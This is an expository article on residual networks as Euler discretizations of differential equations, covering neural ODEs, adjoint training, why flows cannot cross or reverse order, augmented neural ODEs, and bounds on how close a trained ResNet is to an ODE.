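# Residual networks as discretized differential equations and the continuous-depth limit

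## What does it mean to call a residual network a discretized differential equation?

A residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The addition has the same form as one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. Since 2017, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have used this resemblance to design new architectures and prove theorems about very deep networks. It also raises the question of whether the layers of existing networks are separate operations or points along a smooth path. How much the resemblance can settle depends on the exact claim being made, and writers tend to slide from weak claims to strong ones.

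### Layers that add

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing a vector (a list of numbers) through a series of layers. Each layer applies a function with adjustable numbers, the weights, and training consists of adjusting them. The vector that the network carries from layer to layer is its hidden state, written h. In a plain network, layer l computes a new hidden state outright: hₗ₊₁ = gₗ(hₗ). In a residual network it computes

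hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ),

and a layer of this form is a residual block. The added term, which is the difference between successive hidden states, is the layer's update.

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the residual block in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) to fix a problem with training deep networks. Beyond a certain depth, adding layers to a plain network made it worse even on its training data, so overfitting could not be the cause. A deeper network can always match a shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but the training algorithms failed to find that solution. A residual block makes it easy to pass the input through, because this only requires f to be zero. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54% but lowered a residual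 network's error from 27.88% to 25.03%.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" introduced the block without a step size and without deriving it from a differential equation. The paper mentions differential equations only as a field where solvers already run faster by working with residuals. Its original block also applies another nonlinear function after the addition, so it fits the formula above only loosely.

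Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are built on the same addition. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one hidden state per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this state the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between positions and add the result to the stream. MLP blocks, which are small plain networks, process each position separately and add their result too. The final stream is the token's initial vector plus the sum of all the updates. In the comparison with differential equations, the evolving state is the collection of streams at all positions, because attention makes the update at one position depend on the others.

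### Differential equations and flows

An ordinary differential equation, or ODE, gives the rate of change of a state at each moment:

dx/ds = F(x, s).

Here x is the state and s is time. The equation gives a direction and a speed at every point, and a solution is a path that follows them throughout. For example, if dx/ds = x, a quantity grows at a rate equal to its size. Starting from 1, it reaches e = 2.718… at time 1, and starting from 5, it reaches 5e. The flow is the map that takes every starting state to the state the ODE reaches from it after a given time. For this equation, the flow for time 1 is multiplication by e.

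For a flow to exist, F must not change too abruptly from one state to the next. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3. The square root has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero, where its graph becomes vertical. As a result, dx/ds = √x has more than one solution starting from x = 0 at s = 0, since the state can stay at 0 forever or follow x = s²/4. When F has a finite Lipschitz constant in x and varies continuously with s, exactly one solution passes through each state at each moment, so two different solutions never meet. If the constant is K, the distance between them grows by at most a factor of e^(Ks) in time s.

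### Euler's method

Few ODEs have solutions that anyone can write down, so people approximate. Over a short interval Δ, the rate of change is roughly the change divided by Δ:

(x(s + Δ) − x(s)) / Δ ≈ F(x(s), s).

Multiplying out gives x(s + Δ) ≈ x(s) + Δ·F(x(s), s). Euler's method treats this as exact, takes the step, and repeats from the new position. With L equal steps between time 0 and time 1, Δ is 1/L and the rule becomes

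xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + (1/L)·F(xₗ, l/L).

The quantity s = l/L is the depth-time when the steps are layers: the layer number divided by the number of layers.

For dx/ds = x, each step multiplies the state by 1 + 1/L. Starting from x = 1, one step gives 2, while four steps give 1.25, 1.5625, 1.953 and finally 2.441. The error comes from holding the rate constant during a step while the true rate keeps growing. Each step adds an error proportional to 1/L², and there are L steps, so the total error is roughly proportional to 1/L. The last column of the table below repeats the calculation without the factor 1/L.

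| Steps or layers, L | x + (1/L)x, repeated L times | Error against e | x + x, repeated L times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.718 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.441 | 0.277 | 16 |
| 16 | 2.638 | 0.080 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 2.697 | 0.021 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Each fourfold increase in steps divides the error by 2.6, then 3.5, then 3.8, closing in on 4.

### What the factor 1/L changes

A residual block computes h + f(h), while an Euler step computes h + (1/L)f(h). Writers who want the comparison to be more than suggestive usually add the missing factor to the block. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, added a step size to the formula of He and colleagues, partly to "allow for a continuous interpretation of the process". Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, also use an explicit 1/L.

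Without the factor, every layer is an Euler step of size 1, and L layers cover a time span of L. Adding layers then lengthens the time span without making the steps smaller. The last column of the table approximates the solution of dx/ds = x at time 64, but the true value, about 6.2 × 10²⁷, is more than 300 million times larger.

At a fixed depth, however, the factor 1/L makes no difference. Defining F = L·f turns h + f(h) into h + (1/L)F(h) without changing any number in the network, so inspecting a single 48-layer network can't show whether it has the factor. The factor is an assumption about how the network changes with depth. As L grows, updates should shrink in proportion to 1/L while the rescaled updates F keep a moderate size. During training, the weights may grow until they cancel an explicit 1/L, or the updates may shrink even in a network whose formula has no such factor.

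The 1/L factor also does not make neighbouring layers similar. Every update could have size 1/L while layers 20 and 21 move the state in unrelated directions, and F would then change abruptly as s increases. A smooth F(x, s) normally needs depth-smooth weights as well, meaning weights that differ by order 1/L between neighbouring layers.

### Three claims in one phrase

"A ResNet is a discretized ODE" can mean that the formulas match, that a particular network stays close to the solution of an equation, or that trained networks converge to an equation as they get deeper.

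The formula for a residual block matches that of an Euler step whether the block is trained or random. The same is true of any layer whose output has the same length as its input, including a plain layer of constant width, because any such function g can be written as h + (g(h) − h). For example, the layer h → −h, which flips the sign of its input, is exactly one Euler step of size 1 for dx/ds = −2x. But the solution of that ODE starting at 1 reaches about 0.135 at time 1, and no solution that starts positive can become negative, because it would have to meet the constant solution x = 0, which no other solution can touch. The ODE's solution therefore does not describe what the layer does, even though the formulas match exactly, so a match alone is not evidence of how any network works.

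Closeness means that the hidden states of one network, with its weights fixed, lie near the solution of a specified ODE. The ODE has to be specified because a network with L layers determines F only at L values of s, and someone has to choose how F behaves in between. With no restriction on that choice and enough dimensions, one could choose F so that the solutions pass through the hidden states of any handful of inputs, as long as no two of those states coincide at the same layer. Under reasonable choices closeness can fail, and Sander and colleagues warn that the hidden states of a given ResNet can be far from the ODE's solution. They trained 300-layer ResNets on two simple one-dimensional functions. The hidden states traced smooth, separate paths for one function, but for the other the paths were jagged and crossed, which solutions of a single ODE with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot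 do.

Convergence is a property of a sequence of networks, each trained at its own depth L. The sequence has an ODE limit if the networks' hidden states approach the solution of a single ODE as L grows. Whether they do can depend on the factor in the formula, how the weights are initialized, and how training changes them. A 24-layer network can be close to an ODE even if deeper versions of it do not converge. A proof of convergence guarantees closeness to the ODE only for networks that are deep enough, and 24 layers may not be enough.

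The match between a residual layer and an Euler step does not by itself establish a continuous-depth limit. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) rewrites the layer rule with a step of T/L, lets L go to infinity, and concludes that the network "converges formally" to a neural differential equation. In mathematical usage, "formally" means that the limit was taken in the symbols, without a proof that the objects converge. Euler's method does have a convergence theorem, but it assumes a fixed F, followed with ever finer steps. Trained networks don't start from a fixed F. Training picks a new set of weights at each depth, and applying the theorem would require showing that those sets are samples of one common F.

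### Where the idea came from

The mathematician Weinan E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, suggested using the flow of an ODE as the function that one fits to data. The learner adjusts the equation until the flow has moved the data into a position where a simple method, such as linear regression, can finish the job. He observed that the residual network is the simplest discretization of such a system. He also had an argument for why the residual form trains well: if a signal is to pass through hundreds of layers without exploding or dying out, each layer has to be close to the map that changes nothing. (He credits a few papers from 1987 and 1988, among them one by Yann LeCun, with earlier mention of continuous dynamical systems.)

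E adds that numerical accuracy is "not our primary concern"; he cared more about training error, efficiency and stability. So the founding paper treats the ODE as a way to build models, and leaves open whether existing ResNets approximate one accurately.

Haber and Ruthotto studied stability. If a network is an Euler scheme, a small disturbance of the input should grow or shrink roughly as it would under the ODE, depending on the eigenvalues of the weight matrix (the factors by which it stretches certain directions, which may be complex). Their example applies ten identical layers with step size 0.1 to points in the plane. When both eigenvalues are 2, points that start close together move far apart, and Haber and Ruthotto expect such a network to generalize badly. When both are −2, all points move towards the origin and the differences between inputs shrink, which leaves little information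 to learn from. When the eigenvalues are i and −i, the points rotate and the distances between them stay the same, which is the behaviour they wanted.

Even in this favorable case, the network and the ODE differ a little. Haber and Ruthotto quote a stability condition that an Euler step must not stretch any direction, and the rotation slightly violates it, with a stretching factor near the origin of |1 + 0.1i|, about 1.005. Ten layers therefore push points outwards by about 5%, whereas the ODE would keep their distance from the origin constant. Like every Euler error, the excess disappears as the steps shrink, but at a fixed depth it is part of what the network computes.

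Others extended the dictionary from single blocks to whole architectures. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks*, who credit E with first observing the link, matched several published networks with known numerical schemes:

| Network | Numerical scheme |
|---|---|
| ResNet | Forward Euler, the method described above |
| PolyNet | Approximation of backward Euler, which evaluates the rate at the end of the step |
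| FractalNet | Runge–Kutta, which evaluates the rate several times per step |
| RevNet | Forward Euler for two coupled equations |

Some of the matches between networks and numerical methods are only approximate. PolyNet's block computes x + F(x) + F(F(x)), which Lu and colleagues interpret as the first three terms of an infinite series for backward Euler. Backward Euler tolerates large steps, and they say this is why PolyNet can use fewer blocks. But a series cut off after three terms does not, in general, tolerate large steps, so the explanation is weaker than the table makes it look.

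Lu and colleagues also used the correspondence between residual networks and numerical methods to design a new network. They based it on multistep methods, which compute the next state from the last two states instead of one. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, their 56-layer version with 0.85 million weights had an error of 6.31%, against 6.37% for an ordinary ResNet with 110 layers and 1.7 million weights. This result supports using numerical analysis as a source of designs. It doesn't show whether the hidden states of either network stay close to a solution of a differential equation, because an extra connection between layers could help even if they don't. Lu and colleagues go further and attribute the success of such networks mainly to their efficiency in approximating dynamical systems.

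Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, gave the idea its best-known form. They asked what happens "as we add more layers and take smaller steps", then replaced the stack of layers with an ODE that they trained directly, using a numerical solver to compute the output. This produced a new kind of model, the neural ODE, but did not show that any residual network approaches an ODE as it gets deeper.

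### Operations or sampling points

The choice between these claims affects how we understand a trained network. Elhage and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, like turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In small transformers they found "induction heads", parts of attention layers that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers, because they rely on information that a previous layer has put into the residual stream. An explanation like this treats layers as operations in a definite order, and removing one breaks the procedure.

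In Euler's method, by contrast, the individual steps have no separate purposes. The runs with 16 and 64 steps in the example above follow nearly the same curve, because both approximate a solution that does not depend on the number of steps. Lu and colleagues apply this view to trained ResNets. Earlier experiments had shown that a ResNet often keeps its accuracy when a few residual blocks are deleted, but loses it when a layer that shrinks the image is deleted. Lu and colleagues explain this by arguing that deleting a block only changes the step size, whereas the shrinking layers are not part of the ODE.

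Deleting a layer skips a short stretch of the path, since the remaining steps do not lengthen to make up for it. The effect is still small when the steps are small. Removing one step of 64 from the example lowers the result from 2.697 to 2.656, a drop of 1.5%, while removing one of four lowers it by 20%. However, small updates would also make a network tolerate deletion without a smooth path, for instance if many layers did similar work independently of each other.

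In a neural ODE, the evaluations of F sample a continuous path by construction. The solver determines where to evaluate F and may use more points for one input than for another, and Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define the depth of such a model. A 96-layer transformer, by contrast, has a fixed depth and separate weights for each layer. To treat those layers as arbitrary sampling points, we would have to show at least that the hidden states stay close to a smooth path that a different number of steps could follow equally well. To treat a deeper model as a finer sampling of the same path, we would need to show that separately trained models converge as depth increases.

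## What is a neural ODE, and what can its flow not do?

A neural ODE is a model whose output is the solution of an ODE with a neural network as its right-hand side. In the version of Chen and colleagues, the hidden state follows

dh/ds = F(h, s, θ),

where θ stands for the weights. The input sets the starting state h(0), and the output is h(1), the state that the solution reaches at the end. A single network F gives the rate of change at every depth-time. In the simplest versions the weights stay the same throughout, and s enters F as one more input.

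A neural ODE is a flow by definition, so only the solver's errors can make it deviate from one. It also has every limitation that flows have.

### Computing the output

Euler's method could find h(1), but Chen and colleagues prefer solvers that adjust their own step size. An adaptive solver estimates the error of each step, for instance by comparing two formulas of different accuracy, and shortens the step when the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance. The number of evaluations of F then replaces the number of layers as the measure of computation. A user can train with a tight tolerance and loosen it afterwards to get faster, less accurate answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the number of evaluations rose during training, presumably because the motion became more complicated.

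"Neural Ordinary Differential Equations" first tests the model on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. The starting point is a small residual network that shrinks the image twice and then applies six residual blocks. Replacing those six blocks with one neural ODE gives an error of 0.42% with 0.22 million weights, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the residual network. The reduction in weights comes from using the same weights at every depth, which a residual network could also do. MNIST is also easy, since a plain network with one hidden layer reaches an error of 1.60%.

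### Training by solving backwards

Training requires the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight affects the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The usual algorithm, backpropagation, works from the last layer to the first and needs the hidden state at every layer, so the computer must store them all. Sander and colleagues report that training a 152-layer ResNet on batches of 128 ImageNet photographs takes about 22 GiB of memory, while the weights take up 220 MiB.

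The adjoint method avoids the storage by recovering the states when it needs them. It relies on a quantity called the adjoint, a(s), which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the hidden state at depth-time s. After the forward pass, the computer keeps only h(1), works out a(1) from the loss, and solves the following equations together from s = 1 back to s = 0:

- dh/ds = F, which retraces the hidden states
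- da/ds = −a · ∂F/∂h, which carries the sensitivity back through the model

The gradient is the integral of a · ∂F/∂θ from 0 to 1, which the backward solve accumulates as it runs. For example, let F = θh with h(0) = 1, and let the loss be h(1). Then h(s) = e^(θs) and a(s) = e^(θ(1−s)). Since ∂F/∂θ = h, the integrand is a · h = e^θ at every s, so the gradient is e^θ. Differentiating the loss, h(1) = e^θ, with respect to θ gives the same result.

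The memory no longer grows with the number of steps, but the second solve takes time. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) compares the adjoint method with backpropagation through the solver on simulated networks of objects joined by springs. With 100 objects and the shortest interval between observations, the adjoint method used 1,879 MiB and took 5.4 seconds per pass through the data, while backpropagation used 15,954 MiB and took 3.5 seconds. At the longest interval, the adjoint method used 232 MiB instead of 10,030 but took about four times as long, partly because its backward solve needed 224 evaluations while its forward solve needed 74. Chen and colleagues originally reported that the backward solve needed half as many evaluations as the forward one. In 2026, Vanni and colleagues traced that figure to a logging bug, and Chen and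 colleagues have since corrected it to about 0.8 times as many.

The backward solve also may not retrace the forward path accurately. With dh/ds = h and four Euler steps, the state goes from 1 to 2.441. Four Euler steps backwards each multiply the state by 0.75, which gives 0.772 instead of 1. With 64 steps in each direction, the result is 0.984. The problem is worse for flows that pull states together. The equation dh/ds = −10h shrinks the distance between states by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and solving it backwards magnifies errors by the same factor. An error of 0.001 in h(1) becomes an error of 22 in h(0), so the method would compute the gradient along the wrong path.

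Chen and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in practice, and suggest storing a few intermediate states to restart from if it is. *Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* (2021) proposes another remedy, a specially designed backward solver that yields the exact gradient with the same step size as the forward pass. (Sander and colleagues have also adapted the adjoint method to ordinary ResNets, where its accuracy depends on how deep and how smooth the network is.)

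### Why solutions cannot cross

The rule that two solutions of the same ODE never meet is what makes going backwards possible, and its proof is short. Let x(s) and y(s) be two solutions that start at different points, let K be the Lipschitz constant of F, and let D be the squared distance |x − y|². Its rate of change is

dD/ds = 2(x − y) · (F(x, s) − F(y, s)).

The difference between the two values of F is at most K|x − y| in size, so dD/ds can't be lower than −2KD. It follows that e^(2Ks)·D never decreases, because its derivative is e^(2Ks)(dD/ds + 2KD), which is at least zero. Taking square roots gives

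|x(s) − y(s)| ≥ e^(−Ks) · |x(0) − y(0)|.

The right-hand side is positive at every finite time, so the solutions never meet. Chen and colleagues note that F has a finite Lipschitz constant if its weights are finite and it uses standard nonlinear functions such as tanh or ReLU, so the result covers ordinary neural ODEs. The result only rules out two solutions being at the same point at the same time. One solution may pass through a point that another left earlier, and may leave it in a different direction if F depends on s.

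Because solutions cannot meet, they also cannot change order on a line. For example, no flow can send every x to −x. The solution from 1 would start 2 units above the solution from −1 and end 2 units below it. Both solutions are continuous, so the difference between them would have to pass through zero, where they would meet. This is true for any choice of F, even one that changes with s. A residual block with f(x) = −2x can flip the sign because it moves each state in a single step, without passing through the points in between.

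Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, trained a flow on this task and found that it sent all inputs to roughly zero. This is the best it could do by mean squared error, because a map that preserves order cannot send −1 above 0 and 1 below 0. The paper describes ResNets as ODE solutions with large errors, and these errors allow the paths to cross.

However, separate layers alone do not free a network from the restriction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks*, studied residual networks in which every update f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. If a < b, each update changes the gap between them by less than its current size, so b stays above a after every layer. The update −2x, which would turn x into −x in one layer, is excluded because its Lipschitz constant is 2. They trained a five-block network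 of this kind to compute −x for inputs between −10 and 10, and its mean squared error was 33.39, compared with about 33.33 for always outputting zero. With one extra coordinate, set to zero at the input, the error fell below 10⁻¹⁰.

In a residual network of depth L with the factor 1/L, if the rescaled updates F have Lipschitz constant K, each actual update has constant K/L. When L exceeds K, this constant is below 1, and a residual network on a line cannot reverse the order of its inputs, just as a flow cannot. Paths can cross only if an update changes sharply from one state to another, and taking smaller steps along a fixed F eventually makes each update vary too gradually for that.

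### Regions inside other regions

In two or more dimensions, solutions can go around each other, so a flow can carry x to −x by turning the plane halfway around. But Zhang and colleagues prove that no flow in the same space can produce a map that leaves every point of a dividing surface where it is and carries some point from one side to the other. Reflecting a plane in a line is one such map. A flow can't produce it because a reflection has determinant −1, while a flow's determinant is always positive. The determinant measures how a map scales volume near a point, with a minus sign if the map produces a mirror image. A flow starts with determinant 1 and never flattens the space, so its determinant can't pass through zero to become negative.

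The main example of Dupont and colleagues is a classification problem in which the model must output −1 on a disc around the origin and 1 on a ring that surrounds it. The model is a flow followed by a linear layer, so the flow must move the disc and the ring to opposite sides of a straight line. It can't, because a flow is continuous and reversible. It therefore deforms the larger disc that reaches out to the ring's inner edge in a way that sends its boundary to the boundary of the deformed disc and its inside to the inside. Any point inside the deformed disc lies on a segment between two points of its boundary, so if the whole boundary is on one side of a line, everything inside is too, including the image of the smaller disc. The same argument works for nested spheres in higher dimensions. It depends on the linear layer, since a nonlinear output layer could separate the disc from the ring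 even if the flow moved nothing.

*Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) generalizes the result. A flow in the original number of dimensions, with full-rank linear layers around it, cannot represent any function that has a critical point, where the gradient is zero. For example, it cannot represent x² + y², which has a critical point at the origin. At every input, some small change moves the flow's output in a direction that changes the final linear layer's output, so the gradient of the whole function is never zero.

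These results concern exact representation over whole regions, whereas training uses a finite number of points. Dupont and colleagues trained on 1,000 points from the inner region and 2,000 from the outer one. On a line, the neural ODE failed, while a ResNet learned the task easily. In the plane, the neural ODE eventually succeeded because its flow carried the inner points out through gaps between the sampled points of the ring. This required many more evaluations of F, and the model's outputs were wrong for new points near the gap.

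### Adding dimensions

Dupont and colleagues avoid this limitation by appending zeros to the input and solving the ODE in the larger space. They call the result an augmented neural ODE. With a third coordinate, the flow can lift the inner disc out of the plane and leave the ring where it is, which needs only a simple, nearly straight motion. The number of function evaluations hardly increased during training, while it nearly doubled for the ordinary neural ODE.

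They also tested the idea on images by adding channels of zeros to the color channels. The table gives test accuracies averaged over five runs, with the same number of weights in both models. SVHN is a benchmark of photographed house numbers.

| Benchmark | Neural ODE | Augmented neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| SVHN | 81.0% | 83.5% |

The ordinary model needed about 100 evaluations of F to reach the same training loss on CIFAR-10 that the augmented model reached with about 50. Without augmentation, the count sometimes passed 1,000 and training became unstable. Augmented neural ODEs were still slower than ResNets, and their 60.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is poor compared with the roughly 94% that Lu and colleagues report for a 110-layer ResNet. Both models in the table also did worse on MNIST than the neural ODE of Chen and colleagues, which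 had ordinary convolutional layers in front. Those layers increase the number of channels, so that model was already effectively augmented, as Dupont and colleagues point out.

Nested regions may not be what limits neural ODEs on images. A 32×32 color image already has 3,072 coordinates, which gives a flow plenty of room to move points around each other. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) describes the benefit of extra dimensions in image classification as subtle, and finds alternatives to zero-padding that perform as well or better.

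Zhang and colleagues looked for a threshold in the number of extra dimensions by adding between zero and seven empty channels to CIFAR-10 images. In sufficiently large models, channels after the third reduced the test loss less than the first three did. Three extra channels double the number of dimensions, as their theorem on invertible maps requires. But sorting images into ten classes is not an invertible map, and another of their theorems shows that ten extra dimensions are enough for it. A single channel adds 1,024, so the change after the third channel probably has more to do with how easily the models train than with what they can represent.

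### What universal approximation guarantees

A family of models is a universal approximator for a class of functions if it can approximate every function in the class as closely as desired. Zhang and colleagues prove two universal approximation results for neural ODEs with added dimensions, assuming that F can be any function a neural network can approximate.

Their theorem on invertible maps shows that a neural ODE in 2p dimensions can approximate any continuous map g from a p-dimensional space onto itself that has a continuous inverse. In the construction, the p added coordinates start at zero and are then set to a multiple of the displacement g(x) − x. They hold that value while the original coordinates move in a straight line from x to g(x), then return to zero. If two different inputs reach the same point in the original coordinates at the same time, their displacements must differ,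 so the added coordinates keep them apart.

The other theorem covers functions with p inputs and r outputs that need not be invertible. For these, p + r dimensions and a final linear layer are enough. The proof takes an ordinary network G that already approximates the function, keeps the original coordinates fixed, and lets the added ones change at the constant rate G(x). At time 1 the added coordinates contain G(x), and the linear layer reads them off. A single Euler step solves this ODE exactly, so G does all the computation and the flow adds nothing. This kind of universality does not show that gradual motion can replace a network's layers, because F may itself be a network with many layers.

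*Universal Approximation Property of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Teshima, Tojo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, without added dimensions, a chain of several flows followed by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift) can approximate any smooth map with a smooth inverse. The error is small at every point of any bounded, closed region on which the map is defined. This is consistent with a flow's inability to represent x → −x, because the final affine map can be a reflection. On the line, it can be multiplication by −1, so the flows only have to handle maps that preserve order.

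Teshima and colleagues contrast their guarantee with an earlier one by Li, Lin and Shen, which covers all continuous functions under certain conditions but only bounds an average error. A model can satisfy that bound and still be badly wrong on a small part of the input space. The planar neural ODE that squeezed the disc through the ring is an example, because its errors are confined to a narrow channel.

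### Performance against ordinary networks

In 2022, Sander and colleagues wrote that neural ODEs could not compete with ResNets on ImageNet. As far as they knew, the best neural ODEs, which used the same weights at every depth, had only matched an 18-layer ResNet.

In language modelling, newer results look better. In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) built a transformer as an ODE in which the rate of change of each token's state is the sum of an attention term and an MLP term. A small network takes depth-time s as input, and a linear projection of its output gives the weight matrices for that s, so the weights change continuously with depth. The table compares perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, would score 20.

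| Text and model size | Ordinary transformer | Neural ODE transformer | Same weights in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, GPT-small | 22.87 | 22.84 | 36.27 |
| WikiText-103, GPT-medium | 23.38 | 21.94 | 32.95 |
| OpenWebText, GPT-small | 22.60 | 22.06 | – |
| OpenWebText, GPT-medium | 17.85 | 17.67 | – |
| OpenWebText, GPT-large | 15.64 | 15.43 | – |
| OpenWebText, Llama-1B | 10.17 | 9.68 | – |

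The neural ODE version is slightly ahead everywhere, and the poor results in the last column suggest that sharing weights across depth, as earlier models did, hurt performance a great deal. On GPT-medium with WikiText-103, the ordinary model showed signs of overfitting, which exaggerates the gap. Tong and colleagues matched the models in depth, width and number of attention heads, but the models can still differ in their number of trainable values, because the projection stores one matrix for every coordinate of the small network's output, however many layers there are. The largest model is also small by current standards. The results show that continuously varying weights need not hurt a language model, at least up to about a billion weights, but not that the ODE form is the reason for the improvement.

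It is also uncertain how far these models behave as flows. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 18 solver steps, then changed the number to 9, 12, 18 or 24 and fine-tuned it on new text. When they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, the versions with 12, 18 and 24 steps beat a GPT model that had 24 layers throughout, so the original weights are useful at other step counts. But the experiments do not test whether the output stays nearly the same when the number of steps changes, before any further training, as it should if 18 steps follow the solution accurately. A model defined by an ODE but solved with coarse steps can come to depend on its discretization errors, and the trajectories it computes need not obey the rule against crossing.

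### When a network cannot be near a flow

No flow can closely approximate a network on a line that exchanges 1 and −1. Every flow on the line preserves order, so it misses at least one of the two outputs by 1 or more. This holds for any F, however large its Lipschitz constant, and not only for one particular ODE drawn through the network's layers. Order preservation also explains why the paths crossed in only one of Sander and colleagues' two 300-layer ResNets. That network learned −x²/2, which reverses the order of positive inputs, while the other learned x²/2, which preserves it.

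The argument that paths cannot cross applies only in the full space of the network's hidden state. A transformer's hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and two paths that stay far apart in that space can cross in a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out most of them. A network that reverses the sign of one feature can therefore still be close to a flow, because the states may move past each other along the other coordinates. Dupont and colleagues note that most ResNets get these extra dimensions from their first layer, which turns the three color channels of an image into many more.

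A flow can also bring different inputs almost together, so seeing a network do this does not settle whether it behaves like a flow. By the bound above, a flow with K = 10 can reduce a distance by a factor of 22,000, so near-merging conflicts only with flows whose Lipschitz constant is known to be small. For networks with large hidden states, failing to find a map that no flow can produce is little evidence that the network is close to a flow. That closeness has to be measured from the hidden states and weights.

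## When is a given residual network close to a differential equation?

How close a trained network is to an ODE depends on how someone fills the gaps between its layers. Sander and colleagues write the network as

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + (1/L)·f(hₗ, θₗ),

where θₗ stands for the weights of layer l, and the residual function f gives the update before the factor 1/L. An ODE dx/ds = F(x, s) fits this network if F(x, l/L) = f(x, θₗ) at every layer. Between layers l and l + 1, let u rise steadily from 0 to 1. There are two natural ways to define F there:

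- Interpolating the residual functions means computing both layers' updates and mixing them: F(x, s) = (1 − u)·f(x, θₗ) + u·f(x, θₗ₊₁).
- Interpolating the weights means mixing the weights first and computing a single update: F(x, s) = f(x, (1 − u)·θₗ + u·θₗ₊₁).

Both give the same ODE if all layers share their weights, or if f is linear in the weights, as in f = θx. In an ordinary block, which has a nonlinear function between two sets of weights, the two ODEs can differ a lot.

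### A bound on the distance

Proposition 1 of Sander and colleagues limits how far the hidden states can be from the solution x(s) that starts at the same input. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of F with respect to x, and let C be the largest size of ∂F/∂s + (∂F/∂x)·F in the region that the solution passes through. At every layer,

|hₗ − x(l/L)| ≤ C/(2L) · (e^K − 1)/K.

When K is zero, the last factor is 1.

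C is the greatest acceleration of the solution. The solution can accelerate because F changes with depth, which gives the term ∂F/∂s, and because the state moves to places where F has a different value, which gives the term (∂F/∂x)·F. An Euler step holds the rate of change fixed, so it misses the solution by at most C/(2L²), and these errors add up to at most C/(2L) over L steps. The factor (e^K − 1)/K accounts for the growth of early errors in later layers, each of which can multiply an existing error by up to 1 + K/L.

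For dx/ds = x, starting from 1, K is 1 and C is e, which gives a bound of about 2.34/L. With 64 steps, the bound is 0.036 and the actual error is 0.021. If F = as + b, with constants a and b, the error at the end is exactly C/(2L), so no smaller bound of this form holds in general.

The L in the denominator seems to guarantee that deeper networks are closer to their ODEs, but C may grow with L as well. If we interpolate the residual functions, F has to change from one layer's function to the next within a depth-time of 1/L, so

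∂F/∂s = L·(f(x, θₗ₊₁) − f(x, θₗ)).

Let δ be the largest difference between the residual functions of neighbouring layers, and M the largest size of f. C is then at most Lδ + KM, and the bound becomes

(δ + KM/L) · (e^K − 1)/(2K).

The second term in the first bracket vanishes as L grows, but δ need not vanish unless neighbouring layers become more alike. In a network with depth-smooth weights, δ is of order 1/L, and so is the whole bound. If neighbouring layers still differ by a fixed amount as L grows, the bound stays at a fixed size.

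Sander and colleagues give an example in which the error stays fixed too. In it, f equals l at layer l, whatever the input. The network then adds (L − 1)/2 to its input and the ODE adds L/2, so the gap is 1/2 at every depth. This example is rather mild, because the states travel further as L grows and the gap shrinks relative to that distance.

### One network, two equations

Their other example keeps everything bounded. The weights θ alternate between 1 and −1 from layer to layer, and the residual function is f = θ². Both values square to 1, so each of the L layers adds 1/L and the whole network adds 1.

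If we interpolate the weights linearly, the weight falls from 1 to −1 over one interval and rises back to 1 over the next. Within each interval, its square falls from 1 to 0 and returns to 1, so the square's average is the integral of (1 − 2u)² from u = 0 to u = 1, which is 1/3. The ODE therefore adds 1/3 where the network adds 1, and this gap of 2/3 does not depend on the number of layers.

If we interpolate the residual functions instead, F equals 1 everywhere, because the functions we interpolate all equal 1. The ODE then adds exactly 1, and its solution passes through every hidden state of the network. The same hidden states are therefore far from the solution of one ODE and exactly on the solution of another, although the right-hand sides of both ODEs match the network's residual functions at every layer.

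Real networks can have the same problem. For example, reversing the signs of both v and w in a block with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·tanh(wx), leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−wx) = −tanh(wx). If every second layer has its signs reversed, all layers compute the same update, but weights interpolated between layers pass through v = w = 0, where the update is zero. For small inputs, tanh(wx) is close to wx, and the average update under interpolation is again about a third of the update the layers compute. Initializing layers with independent random weights does nothing to make these signs match.

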